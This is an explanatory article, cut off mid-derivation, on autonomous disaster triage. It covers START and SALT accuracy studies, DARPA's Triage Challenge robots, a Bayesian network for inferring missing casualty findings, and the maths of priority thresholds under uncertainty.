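# Autonomous triage with limited data and no clear right answer

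## What triage decides, and three ways the answer can be missing

Triage means sorting patients by priority when carers cannot treat them all at once. Armies developed it for battle casualties, and civilian emergency services later adopted it for train crashes, bombings and other disasters. Hospital emergency departments use a milder form every day. In each setting, someone looks briefly at each patient, estimates how urgent the case is and assigns a category. The categories determine who gets the next free medic or ambulance.

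An autonomous triage system is a machine whose priority decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Software that only recommends a priority is decision support. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded work in this area through a research programme called In the Moment and the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition in finding casualties and judging their condition. Judging whether an autonomous triage system does its job requires some idea of what the right priority would have been. At a disaster, that answer is often missing, and it can be missing for different reasons.

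### From the emergency department to the disaster scene

Nurses who use the Emergency Severity Index, a common emergency-department scale, first ask whether the patient is dying. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, they check the airway, breathing and pulse, and look for signs such as severe respiratory distress or an oxygen saturation below 90%. *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students* describes the scale's five levels, which run from life-threatening conditions down to the least acute. A department that sorts its patients this way still expects to treat all of them, so triage there decides who waits.

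A mass-casualty incident is an event with more casualties than the carers present can treat. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) describes a shift in aim from the best outcome for each patient to the best outcome for the greatest number. A patient whom an emergency department would treat first may receive only pain relief at a disaster. Responders must also decide faster and with less information, and American ambulance crews rarely get to practise this kind of triage outside drills.

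Most disaster protocols have four or five categories. *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, the US health department's text of one widely used protocol, defines them by how long a patient can wait. An *immediate* patient (red tag) needs attention within minutes, or an hour at most. A *delayed* patient (yellow) has serious and possibly life-threatening injuries but should stay stable for several hours. *Minor* or *minimal* patients (green) are the walking wounded, who are unlikely to get worse over days. *Expectant* patients are unlikely to survive, because of their injuries, the care available or both, and should get palliative care.

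A fire department and a hospital in California introduced START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) in 1983. The responder gives a green tag to anyone who can walk, then checks whether each remaining patient is breathing. If not, the responder opens the airway. A patient who still does not breathe gets a black tag, and one who starts again gets a red one. According to StatPearls, a patient who was already breathing gets a red tag for any one of three findings: more than 30 breaths a minute, poor circulation (no pulse at the wrist, or skin that takes over two seconds to regain its colour after pressure), or a failure to follow simple commands. Everyone else gets a yellow tag. For example, a woman with a broken thigh who cannot stand, but who breathes 22 times a minute, has a wrist pulse and squeezes a hand when asked, gets a yellow tag.

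Lerner and colleagues' committee reviewed nine existing triage systems, found none that it could call validated, and assembled SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport). The responder first tells everyone who can walk to go to a given spot, then asks the rest to wave. The responder then assesses people individually, starting with those who lie still or are plainly bleeding heavily, then those who wave, and finally the walkers. The responder does not automatically tag walkers green, since some have injuries that need prompt treatment. Before choosing a patient's category, the responder takes any quick measures needed, such as stopping major bleeding, opening the airway or injecting an antidote.

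Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, a one-page flowchart, gives the remaining steps. The responder classifies a patient who is not breathing as dead. For everyone else, the responder checks whether the patient obeys commands or moves with purpose, has a pulse in the limbs, is not struggling to breathe, and has no uncontrolled major bleeding. A patient who passes all four checks is classified as minimal if the injuries are minor and delayed if they are not. If any check fails, the responder has to judge whether the patient is likely to survive given current resources, and classifies the patient as immediate if so and expectant if not.

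That last judgement makes a patient's category depend on everyone else at the scene. Lerner and colleagues point out that thirty victims with four ambulances is a different problem from thirty victims with sixteen, and they want responders to re-examine expectant patients as help arrives. A responder following START never has to make this judgement, because they give the black tag only to people who do not breathe even with an open airway.

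### Three kinds of missing answer

"Limited data and no right answer" can mean that nobody knows enough about the patient, that there are too few comparable emergencies to learn from, or that people who know all the facts still want different things.

Triage after the Paris attacks illustrates how responders can lack facts about a patient. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which people with penetrating wounds to the trunk typically received too low a priority, while people bleeding visibly from wounds that pressure could control often received too high a one. Someone bleeding inside the chest may still talk and have a pulse. That person has a correct priority, but the responder lacks a fact that a scan, or a second look ten minutes later, might supply.

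A shortage of past cases is a different problem, and it affects the people who build the system. Kim, You and colleagues (2018), in *A data-driven artificial intelligence model for remote triage in the prehospital environment*, aimed to triage disaster casualties using wearable sensors. They trained their software on 460,865 records from American trauma centres, choosing blunt and penetrating injuries because disasters cause similar ones. Their best model, a neural network, used age, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and a simplified consciousness score. It reached an AUC of 0.89, against 0.78 for an established trauma score. (AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor as more likely to live than a randomly chosen patient who died.) But all these patients had reached a hospital, and the model learned to predict death in the emergency department, so the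 records can't be used to learn how someone with the same readings fares after three hours waiting at the scene of a disaster.

Better records are hard to get because disasters are infrequent and poorly documented. Lerner and colleagues consider prospective research on disaster response difficult, if not impossible. Matt Turek, who managed In the Moment, concluded in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) that hard triage decisions will probably need methods that do not rely mainly on training data, because methods that rely mainly on it tend to be brittle.

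Now suppose both kinds of information are available. One surgical team has one free hour. It can operate on a patient who is certain to die without surgery and has a 50% chance of surviving with it, or it can treat three patients, raising each one's chance of survival from 70% to 90%. Operating adds 0.5 expected survivors, and treating the three adds 0.6. A surgeon who wants the most survivors would treat the three, while one who thinks the person facing certain death has the stronger claim would operate. This is a contested case, meaning that informed experts still disagree after they agree on the facts.

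A chest scan would have helped in Paris, and a good register of disaster patients would help Kim and colleagues. Data can sometimes remove a conflict of values too, for instance by showing that all three patients would recover without treatment. But where the conflict remains, the surgeons cannot learn from any measurement how to weigh a small gain in expected survivors against the claim of the worst-off patient.

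DARPA's definition of a difficult decision does not distinguish between these things. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Turek said that a decision is difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values make the choice hard. He contrasted this with driving, where traffic signs and the rules of the road determine which responses are right and wrong. Conventional AI testing requires people to agree on such responses first.

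The definition describes disasters realistically, since uncertainty, haste and conflicting values tend to occur together, but it is less useful for testing whether a case is contested. Two medics may disagree only because one of them miscounted a pulse, and that disagreement will disappear once they compare notes. Experts also agree on a good deal. In *Sudden-Onset Disaster Mass-Casualty Incident Response*, 62 international experts considered statements about disaster care over three rounds, and they reached consensus on 18 statements about triage but not on six others. Finding the contested cases would require giving experts the same facts and enough time, then seeing where they still disagree.

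The two are easily mixed, as in SALT's survival question. To judge whether a patient is "likely to survive given current resources", a responder has to predict the patient's chance of survival, which they can get wrong, and decide how small a chance is too small to justify using resources. Two responders who give different answers may disagree about either the chance or the cutoff.

### How well people do it

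A test of triage compares each decision with a reference answer. Under-triage means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition warrants, which endangers them directly. Over-triage means giving a higher priority than warranted, which endangers other patients by using up carers and ambulances. Lerner and colleagues cite a review that found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor outcomes in mass-casualty incidents.

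Franc, Kirkland and colleagues (2021) give the broadest estimate of START's accuracy in *METASTART*. They reviewed 32 studies and could pool overall accuracy from 24 of them. Responders chose the correct category 73% of the time (95% confidence interval 67 to 78%), though results in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%. Accuracy was highest for green patients, at 87%, and lowest for yellow ones, at 66%. The reviewers concluded that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool.

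These reviews give no comparable pooled figure for SALT. Franc and colleagues quote recent single studies with accuracies from 52% to 79%. In *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations*, Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues (2023) found three studies of SALT and nine of START, and judged the whole set too varied to pool.

Newer exercises have produced somewhat better scores. Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, analysed 1,090 simulated casualties from full-scale START exercises. Park and colleagues compared Ten Second Triage, a British tool that doesn't require measured vital signs, with the older NHS tool in a simulated attack with 37 casualties. Results from real events are much rarer. The example below comes from a 2002 train crash in the United States, for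 which researchers compared 132 patients' START tags with the patients' later outcomes.

| Source | Setting | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franc and colleagues | START, pooled, mostly simulations | 73% | 14% | 10% |
| Carenzo and colleagues | START, full-scale exercises | 83.6% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| Park and colleagues | Ten Second Triage, simulated attack | 80.3% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
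| Park and colleagues | Older NHS tool, same simulation | 79.3% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| Lerner and colleagues | START, real train crash | 48% | 49% | 2% |

One crash cannot establish how far performance falls in the field, but simulations do overstate how well people perform. In Carenzo and colleagues' exercises, the casualties wore cards listing their vital signs, so nobody had to count breaths in the noise and dark, and about one decision in six was still wrong. Over-triage was more common among patients with a fast heart rate, which START does not consider. The researchers suspect that clinicians were adding their own judgement to the protocol. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on who set the reference answer. In seven of the 15 live-simulation studies that Marcussen and colleagues reviewed, the study's authors had set it alone.

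Accuracy also doesn't measure speed. In the one run that used only the older tool, responders took about 40 seconds per casualty, compared with about 10 with Ten Second Triage. The last casualty who needed a rapid life-saving measure in that run got it after 1,377 seconds, while the longest such wait with Ten Second Triage was 416 seconds.

All these exercises test whether people apply a protocol as its designers intended. The figures are worse for whether the protocol picks out the right patients. *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that applied protocols to hospital trauma records and checked which patients had needed a life-saving intervention. START put only 44 to 58% of those patients in the red category, depending on the comparison, while keeping about 94% of the others out of it. Marcussen and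 colleagues urge caution, partly because most of the studies had to infer a wrist pulse from recorded blood pressure. Still, on these figures a responder who applied START flawlessly would miss around half of the critically injured.

Consistency between people is a separate measure. Researchers usually express it as kappa or alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. *Inter-Rater Reliability and Agreement Among Mass-Casualty Incident Algorithms* (Fisher, Claudius and colleagues, 2022) reports a kappa of at least 0.94 for START and its children's version when three trained raters sorted 247 injured children from written records. SALT had the lowest agreement of the five protocols, and Fisher and colleagues point to its subjective components.

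In *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020), raters imagined the same children in incidents of different sizes. Kappa was 0.37 to 0.59 with ten victims and 0.05 to 0.36 with a thousand. As the imagined disaster grew, the share of patients rated expectant stayed stable and the share rated minor increased, so a good part of the disagreement may have been about what counts as a minor injury rather than whom to give up on.

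Agreement is often poor in more ordinary settings too. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* tested an ambulance version of the South African Triage Scale and found an alpha of 0.60. Between them, the raters placed nine of the 30 written cases in all four categories. Emergency-department nurses using the Emergency Severity Index agreed more closely, with an alpha of 0.78 in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*. For admission to intensive care, *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* reports agreement of 0.51 between physicians, rising to 0.61 when an algorithm set the priorities.

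People can also agree and still be wrong. In *Validity and reliability of the South African Triage Scale in prehospital providers*, ambulance crews agreed fairly well with one another (kappa 0.71), but 43% of their scores were incorrect.

Consistency is the easy part of the human standard for a machine to meet, because a fixed program gives the same output for the same readings. The accuracy to beat is around 73 to 84%, which is how people score in START exercises. A system that reaches 85% on tidy written cases has matched people working under similar conditions, but its performance at a real crash is still unknown, and human performance there is mostly unknown too.

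### Degrees of autonomy, and trust

How much that performance matters depends on the person's role in the decision. With decision support, nothing happens until a person approves the recommendation. In a system with a veto, the machine's priority takes effect unless someone stops it. In a fully autonomous system, no one is there to intervene. Turek expected In the Moment to lead to both fully automated systems and semi-automated ones that people can override. A veto is useful only if there is time to use it. If a machine sorts a casualty every ten seconds and a lone supervisor needs thirty seconds to check each one, the supervisor will overrule few of its decisions, and the system is close to fully autonomous despite the veto.

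Delegation means letting a machine decide in one's place. Trust is the willingness to rely on the machine, and the machine is trustworthy if it merits that reliance. DARPA planned to measure trust by showing triage professionals sets of decisions, without revealing whether a human or an algorithm had made them, and asking which decision-maker they would delegate to. This measures what professionals will accept, which can differ from what they should accept. For example, a colleague with the same habits as the South African ambulance crews would have approved many of the crews' incorrect scores.

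## Finding casualties and estimating their condition from poor observations

Robots in the DARPA Triage Challenge had to check breathing, pulse and responsiveness, much as a medic applying START does, but without touching anyone. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) required ground robots to stay at least two metres from every casualty and typical drones at least six. At that range a robot can't press on a fingertip or feel a belly for internal bleeding, and smoke, rubble or a car door may hide most of the person. An autonomous triage system therefore needs a way to estimate what its incomplete readings leave out before it can set a priority.

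### From sensor readings to findings

Several teams sent out drones and ground robots together. The University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes a system in which drones find casualties and view them from above, while ground robots measure vital signs and look for injuries. Drones are poor at close examination because they have short flight times and are hard to hold still in wind. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* that camera motion can hide the small chest movements that show how someone is breathing.

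RoboScout, the University of Maryland team that won the 2026 final, reads the pulse from skin colour. According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), a robot dog extends an arm and points a 4K camera at the person's forehead and cheeks. Each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin by an amount too small to see. Software records the colour over time and calculates its frequency spectrum, where a peak at 1.2 cycles a second means 72 beats a minute. The raw spectrum of a ten-second clip has points only every 0.1 cycles a second, or six beats a minute, so an accurate reading needs a longer clip or interpolation. A 3D camera measures breathing in the same way, by tracking the rise and fall of the chest.

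Radar can detect the same chest movement in darkness or through a blanket because it measures small changes in distance. Any other movement interferes with these methods. In the vital-signs test at the final, DARPA let robots ask role players to keep still for up to 30 seconds, which a person in pain may not be able to do.

A robot with a microphone and a loudspeaker can test a casualty's alertness. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in*, describes RoboScout's dogs hearing screams and talking with victims during a staged crash. DARPA divided alertness into eyes, speech and movement. Speech was "normal" if the person answered coherently within two prompts, "abnormal" if the answer was confused, and "absent" if the person made no sound after two prompts. If a role player told the robot about an injury, DARPA counted that injury as detectable.

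Software recognises bleeding and wounds by comparing images with examples it has learned from. DARPA defined severe bleeding as visible blood that oozes, squirts or pools, or that appears on at least four regions of the body. A person who bleeds only into the chest or abdomen doesn't meet that definition. A robot that looks for external blood could therefore easily under-triage trunk wounds, as responders did after the Paris attacks.

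Each detector produces a label, such as "severe bleeding: present". The labels may contradict one another because each detector works alone. Rusiecki and colleagues give the example of one module that correctly identifies an amputation while another detects slight movements and wrongly reports normal motor alertness. Other labels are missing because the relevant part of the body, such as a leg, is hidden from view. Engineers could train a program to reconcile the labels and fill the gaps if they had records of many thousands of disaster casualties, but those records don't exist.

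### Why disaster data are scarce, and what replaces them

Jeremy Pamplin, a physician and retired US Army colonel, ran the DARPA Triage Challenge. In TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, he explains that every mass-casualty incident is unique and unpredictable, that trauma patients can't consent in advance, and that nobody knows when they will need care. Rusiecki and colleagues found no relevant public dataset. They add that a useful one would have to be free of labelling errors, because a program trained on wrong labels may misjudge a real patient.

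Privacy and research rules further limit the available data. DARPA gave teams images that the US Army's Institute of Surgical Research had stripped of identifying details as far as practicable. DARPA barred self-funded teams from collecting or using any other human data for the challenge because it could not supervise their research.

Trauma registries are one substitute. The hospital records that Kim and colleagues used describe real injuries and deaths, and RoboScout feeds statistics from real trauma cases into Morty, the program that calculates each patient's evacuation priority. But registry entries consist of measurements and diagnoses. With enough entries, an engineer can learn how often a crushed pelvis leads to death, but they don't show what the injury looks like in drone footage at dusk.

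Engineers can also simulate the body. RoboScout rehearsed with manikins that appear to breathe, pulsate and bleed, and it added synthetic images to its training set of more than 4,000 colour pictures and 1,000 thermal and 3D ones. Actors provide faces, voices and real pulses, and can lie in real mud. Engineers know the right answers for pictures of manikins and actors, but the pictures show only injuries that somebody thought to stage. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, the RoboScout engineer Joshua Gaus warns that robots will miss anything absent from their training data, whereas people are good at recognising unusual cases.

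Expert rules can be written without pictures of casualties, because a clinician who has treated amputations can say how often they come with severe bleeding, and an engineer can turn that answer into a probability.

### A Bayesian network built from experts' rules

Team Chiron, a competition team led from Carnegie Mellon University, relied on such rules. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes in labels from separate detectors and estimates all the missing labels.

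A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each fact. An arrow from "head wound" to "eyes closed" means that the chance of closed eyes depends on whether the person has a head wound. The facts whose arrows lead into a given fact are its parents. The probability of any complete description of a patient is then a product with one factor for each fact:

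P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | Pa(Xᵢ))

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the facts, Pa(Xᵢ) are the parents of Xᵢ, and ∏ means to multiply the factors for every i.

The formula reduces how much the experts have to estimate. Rusiecki and colleagues list nine findings that DARPA scored for each casualty, which can combine in 6,912 ways. Nobody can estimate 6,912 probabilities from experience. With the network, an expert only has to estimate how each finding depends on its parents, for instance how often the eyes are closed with and without a head wound. But the engineers have to assume that the diagram leaves out no important link. If it has no arrow between closed eyes and confused speech, for example, the network treats the two as related only through shared causes such as a head wound.

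Three experts, each with more than ten years of field experience in emergency medicine, supplied the medical knowledge. The engineers interviewed them individually about which signs matter and how they relate. The engineers then drafted the arrows and tables, asked the experts to challenge the draft, and adjusted the numbers by hand.

The engineers used a convention to turn verbal statements about causal links into probabilities. For a strong link, such as "a leg amputation almost always causes severe bleeding", they chose a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. For a moderate link, such as that between head injury and abnormal speech, they chose 0.4 to 0.6, and for a weak one they chose a value close to the finding's baseline probability. The only entry they state explicitly is a 0.7 probability of closed eyes given a head wound, which falls between the moderate and strong ranges.

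These bands are wide. At 0.8, one leg amputation in five comes without severe bleeding, compared with one in twenty at 0.95. Rusiecki and colleagues don't report how closely the three experts agreed, so a reader can't tell whether they would have disagreed over such a difference.

Once the tables are complete, the network can reason from effects back to causes. Suppose a camera sees closed eyes. Take the 0.7 from the paper, and assume for illustration that 30% of casualties at the scene have a head wound and that 10% of the others also have their eyes closed. Bayes' rule gives

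P(head wound | eyes closed) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

In other words, of 100 casualties, 21 have closed eyes and a head wound, and seven have closed eyes without a head wound. So 21 of the 28 people with closed eyes have a head wound. Seeing closed eyes therefore raises the probability of a head wound from 30% to 75%, although no detector examined the head. Seeing open eyes would lower it to 12.5%.

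The new estimate then changes others. If half of the people with head wounds speak abnormally and a tenth of everyone else does, the chance of abnormal speech rises from 22% before the camera recorded the eyes to 40% afterward, even if the microphone picked up nothing. This is how the network estimates findings that no sensor recorded. But because 40% is still less than half, a program that reports only the most likely label will report normal speech both before and after the observation.

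The network also treated every label as certain. The detectors, which separate groups had built, provided labels without any measure of confidence. Suppose the eye detector is right 80% of the time, whether the eyes are open or closed. A report of closed eyes then justifies a 51% probability of a head wound, but a network that treats the report as certain calculates 75%. Rusiecki and colleagues suggest adding confidence scores in later versions.

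### The test on 20 casualties

The team tested the network at the challenge's first event, in 2024. Its robots surveyed an open battlefield with 11 casualties and an ambushed convoy with nine, played by volunteers and manikins. Each casualty required nine findings, for a total of 180. The robots failed to locate one casualty at the convoy, which left 171. The table compares the detectors' own labels with the labels after the network filled the gaps. The last column shows the average score for picking at random among the permitted answers for the 19 casualties they found.

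| Finding | Permitted answers | Detectors alone, correct | With the network, correct | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 2 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 19 | 9.5 |
| Respiratory distress | 2 | 5 of 6 | 16 of 19 | 9.5 |
| Head injury | 2 | no attempts | 15 of 19 | 9.5 |
| Torso injury | 2 | no attempts | 11 of 19 | 9.5 |
| Leg injury | 3 | 8 of 14 | 11 of 19 | 6.3 |
| Arm injury | 3 | 3 of 14 | 8 of 19 | 6.3 |
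| Eyes | 3 | 0 of 1 | 8 of 19 | 6.3 |
| Speech | 4 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 19 | 4.8 |
| Movement | 4 | no attempts | 8 of 19 | 4.8 |
| Total | | 25 of 55 | 96 of 171 | 66.5 |

Correct findings rose from 25 to 96, or from 14% to 53% of the 180. Rusiecki and colleagues call this a rise in overall triage accuracy, but the test scored findings about the body, not whether casualties were placed in the right triage category. Most of the gain came from making more attempts, which tripled from 55 to 171, while accuracy per attempt rose only from 46% to 56%. At the detectors' original accuracy, 171 attempts would have produced about 78 correct findings, so roughly 53 of the 71 extra correct findings come from the additional attempts and 18 from the higher accuracy.

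The added answers were also more accurate than the detectors' own. If the network did not change the original 55 labels, as it should not when it treats them as certain, then 71 of its 116 additions were correct, or 61%. This is odd because the additions were guesses about unseen findings, while the detectors' labels were based on sensor data. One explanation is that the network mostly output whatever the experts' tables made most likely before any observation, and that this was usually right.

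The clearest case is head injury, where the network got 15 of 19 casualties right with no detector reports about anyone's head. If 15 of those 19 people had no head wound, a program that always answered "normal" would have scored the same. The companion paper shows that the network beats random guessing on every finding, but it doesn't compare the network with a constant guess. Neither paper gives the number of casualties who had each injury, so the constant guess can't be scored exactly.

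The network got 56% of its attempts right, or about five findings in nine. A program that always answered "normal" would have done better if the casualties had averaged fewer than four abnormal findings each. For a man with a wounded leg and severe bleeding who is breathing well and fully alert, that program would get seven of the nine findings right but miss the bleeding that will kill him. A count of correct findings gives that error the same weight as any other.

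DARPA weighted the findings differently, with up to 12 points available for each casualty. Correct answers about bleeding and breathing earned four points each in the first half of the run and two each later. The four injury findings together earned up to two points, as did the three alertness findings. Rusiecki and colleagues report the score in each scenario as a percentage of the available points. The network raised the score from 25 to 61 of 132 points (19% to 46%) on the open battlefield, and from 16 to 45 of 108 (15% to 42%) at the convoy. The paper's abstract gives the two pairs of scores in reverse order.

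Even when measured by points, though, giving the same early answers for every casualty would earn seven of 12 points, or 58%, for the man with the wounded leg. Wrong and missing answers also both scored zero, so filling in every blank could raise a team's score but not lower it.

The figures leave out a third scenario, an airplane crash, because a hardware failure before the start kept the team from collecting consistent data. Leaving it out is fair when studying the network by itself, but a measure of how often the whole system reports on a casualty would have to include that run, and the 95% coverage would fall. The test does show that the network kept producing answers when most of its detectors reported nothing. It is still unclear whether those answers are informative about the individual patient. Publishing the true findings for the 20 casualties would do much to settle that question.

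### The DARPA Triage Challenge, 2024 to 2026

DARPA ran its challenge as three yearly events. In the Systems competition, teams sent robots to examine casualties from a distance. In the Data competition, they wrote programs to predict which patients would need a life-saving intervention, using data from sensors that medics attach at a later stage of care. DARPA scored these predictions against the interventions that followed within a set period, ignoring any that came too soon for the prediction to be useful. The score therefore measures how well the programs predicted what clinicians did, which isn't quite the same as what patients needed. A team called Disruptors won the $1 million top prize in 2026.

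DART, a drone team from the research organisation Battelle, won the Systems competition in both 2024 and 2025, and Team Chiron came fourth of 11 in 2024. In 2025 DARPA began working with human medics on the courses and subtracted points for wrong reports. On DARPA's leaderboard for that year, DART scored 728, RoboScout 630 and Chiron 357. These scores reflect robots, sensors and software together, so they don't show how well Chiron's network performed under the penalties.

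The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. DARPA first tested each ability separately, on four courses it called gates. These covered finding casualties, a first triage within five minutes, a fuller assessment of injuries, and vital signs. In the five-minute test, teams put each casualty into one of five categories: urgent because of bleeding, urgent because of breathing, non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, or deceased. Every casualty had one reference answer. There was no expectant category, so the robots never had to decide, as responders using SALT do, whether a living patient is worth the resources.

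DARPA scored both speed and accuracy. Every five seconds it checked the reports, added one point for each casualty correctly assessed by then, and subtracted half a point for each wrong assessment. It then divided the sum by the highest possible total. A correct report one minute into the five-minute period thus earned about 80% of the credit for that casualty. A report gains points on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, so even a weak hunch can raise the score, although a random guess among five categories lowers it on average.

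The scoring rule for alertness and evacuation priority in the injury test was more lenient towards guessing. The score was the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct, wrong and missing answers, so a blank lowered the score as much as a mistake. A system that called for a medic instead of judging a patient whose condition was unclear would have earned no credit for doing so.

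The four best teams advanced to runs with two medics, whose phones showed the robots' findings on a map. The robots had ten minutes on the course before the medics entered. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a scripted time of death, and DARPA counted the person as treated if a medic arrived early enough to have given treatment. These arrivals counted for 20% of the score. Finding casualties quickly and triaging them quickly counted for 25% each, and identifying who most needed evacuation counted for 30%.

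RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize and DART came second. But on DARPA's list of winners, DART also has the prizes for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries, while RoboScout has only the one for vital signs. TecnoAndroid's account suggests that the order changed once medics joined in because DART's drones, though very fast, assessed each casualty only once, while RoboScout's robots kept returning to patients.

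In the last round, RoboScout stopped treatment five minutes before the end to review its priorities and found three hidden cases of internal bleeding. The review was good practice and also suited the scoring, because DARPA judged evacuation priority on each casualty's state in the last five minutes.

DARPA also had two medics search without robots, as a baseline. Infobae reports that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while the unaided medics found about half. UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства* gives the same result, but both outlets take it from Ars Technica, an American technology site, so the two reports aren't independent confirmation.

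It is also unclear whether "half" means the unaided medics missed about 17 people or about 27. Infobae reports 54 casualties in the tornado scenario. TecnoAndroid opens with the same number but then describes two semi-final scenarios, including the tornado, with 34 casualties each. DARPA's list of winners gives no count. The larger number may include people who were dead or unhurt, but neither outlet explains the difference.

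Either way, the effect is large, and it is mostly on searching. Two medics can't look inside every basement and car in the time available, while a fleet of up to ten robots with a ten-minute start can cover far more ground. The comparison doesn't measure how often the robots judged a casualty's condition correctly.

The robots also had help from human operators. RoboScout's crew steered manually for almost 40% of each run, just inside the limit for a 15-point bonus that DARPA gave to teams whose machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time. On every course, DARPA required the software to locate, assess and categorise casualties with no human involvement, and didn't even allow a team member to confirm a category that the software proposed. But steering included aiming the sensors, so an operator could help the software find a casualty by turning a camera towards a half-hidden leg.

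Herschbach (2026), in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, reports that after the final, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, declared that human-machine teams had decisively outperformed every other approach. The baseline supports his claim insofar as it compares medics with and without robots. In the runs with medics, the medics still chose whom to treat, so the robots' priorities were decision support rather than autonomous triage.

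### What a scripted injury can test

About 500 volunteers, chosen from nearly 8,000 applicants, played the casualties. In a staged disaster, every team faces the same scene and the judges know the right answers, which is almost never true of real disasters. It tests whether a robot can get down a staircase, find a person in smoke and tell a role player from a bystander. The make-up was realistic enough to be useful for some sensors. For example, crews warmed the fake blood so that it would cool on the ground as real blood does, which matters for thermal cameras.

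Vital signs are harder to stage because nobody can act out an abnormal pulse. According to TecnoAndroid, the solution was to use athletes who pedalled exercise bikes and endurance athletes whose hearts beat about 40 times a minute at rest. DARPA (2026) measured the role players' true heart and breathing rates with chest straps, and counted a robot's reading as correct if it came within five heartbeats or three breaths a minute. These tests show whether a camera can read fast and slow pulses, but not whether it can read them in someone who is bleeding to death. Exercise flushes a cyclist's face, whereas blood loss narrows the vessels in the skin, so the colour signal should be weakest in the patients who most need help.

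The connections between signs are scripted too. Each role player wore a small box with an earpiece that announced when the casualty's condition worsened. Under DARPA's rules, evacuation priority depended largely on alertness, so a robot could presumably detect internal bleeding by noticing that a role player had stopped responding. A real patient's pulse might rise first, or the patient might stay lucid until shortly before collapsing.

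This limitation matters particularly for a system like Carnegie Mellon's, whose engineers relied on clinicians to tell them how signs go together. The scenario's designers made the same kind of judgment when they decided which combinations of signs the casualties would have. A high score would show that the clinicians and designers agree, but their shared view may not match what happens in injured bodies.

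Teams can also adapt their systems to a staged test. Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, admitted that nothing worked on the first day, and the team retrained its models overnight. That was sensible engineering, but a team at a real disaster could not retrain overnight and try again.

Pamplin also wants the teams' models checked on real trauma patients, since the teams developed them mostly in simulation. He expects robots to move on to physically rescuing people, and moving a patient without knowing exactly what is wrong can injure or kill them. Teams could test the models by pointing the same cameras at patients arriving in a trauma unit and comparing the models' estimates with results from monitors and scans. RoboScout is already adapting its software for helmets, body cameras and smartphones, which could make such recordings easier. This test would not show how well the models work in poor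 light or on people trapped under rubble.

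## From an uncertain estimate to a priority

Suppose a robot's software estimates a 40% chance that a casualty is bleeding internally. The casualty's priority depends on that estimate, but also on how much treatment would help, how long it would take, and who else needs the same medic.

Imagine one medic with ten minutes and three casualties. Casualty A needs all ten minutes, while B and C need five each.

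| Casualty | Minutes needed | Chance of survival untreated | Chance of survival treated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Treating A adds 0.5 expected survivors and treating both B and C adds 0.45, so a medic who wants the most survivors treats A. If treatment raised A's chance of survival only to 0.7, treating A would add 0.4, and the medic would treat B and C first.

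Simple rankings can miss this. By gain per minute, B comes first (0.06), then A (0.05) and C (0.03). But a program that started with B would have too little time left for A, and would gain a total of 0.45 when 0.5 was possible. To avoid this, a program has to compare whole plans instead of ranking casualties one at a time.

Ranking by risk of death has a different flaw, since the patient most likely to die isn't always the one treatment helps most. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) estimates survival when a hospital admits patients to scarce intensive-care beds by predicted risk. In one analysis, survival under this rule was consistently lower than under the admission rule the paper estimated to be best.

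### The threshold for treating a casualty as urgent

Now suppose the medic doesn't know what is wrong with A. A has a bleed with probability p, in which case treatment adds 0.5 to A's chance of survival. Otherwise it adds nothing. If the medic treats A and there is no bleed, the loss from over-triage, C_over, is the 0.45 expected survivors that treating B and C would have added. If the medic passes A over and there is a bleed, the loss from under-triage, C_under, is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05.

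The expected cost of treating A is (1 − p) × C_over, and the expected cost of passing A over is p × C_under. Treating A is better when

(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

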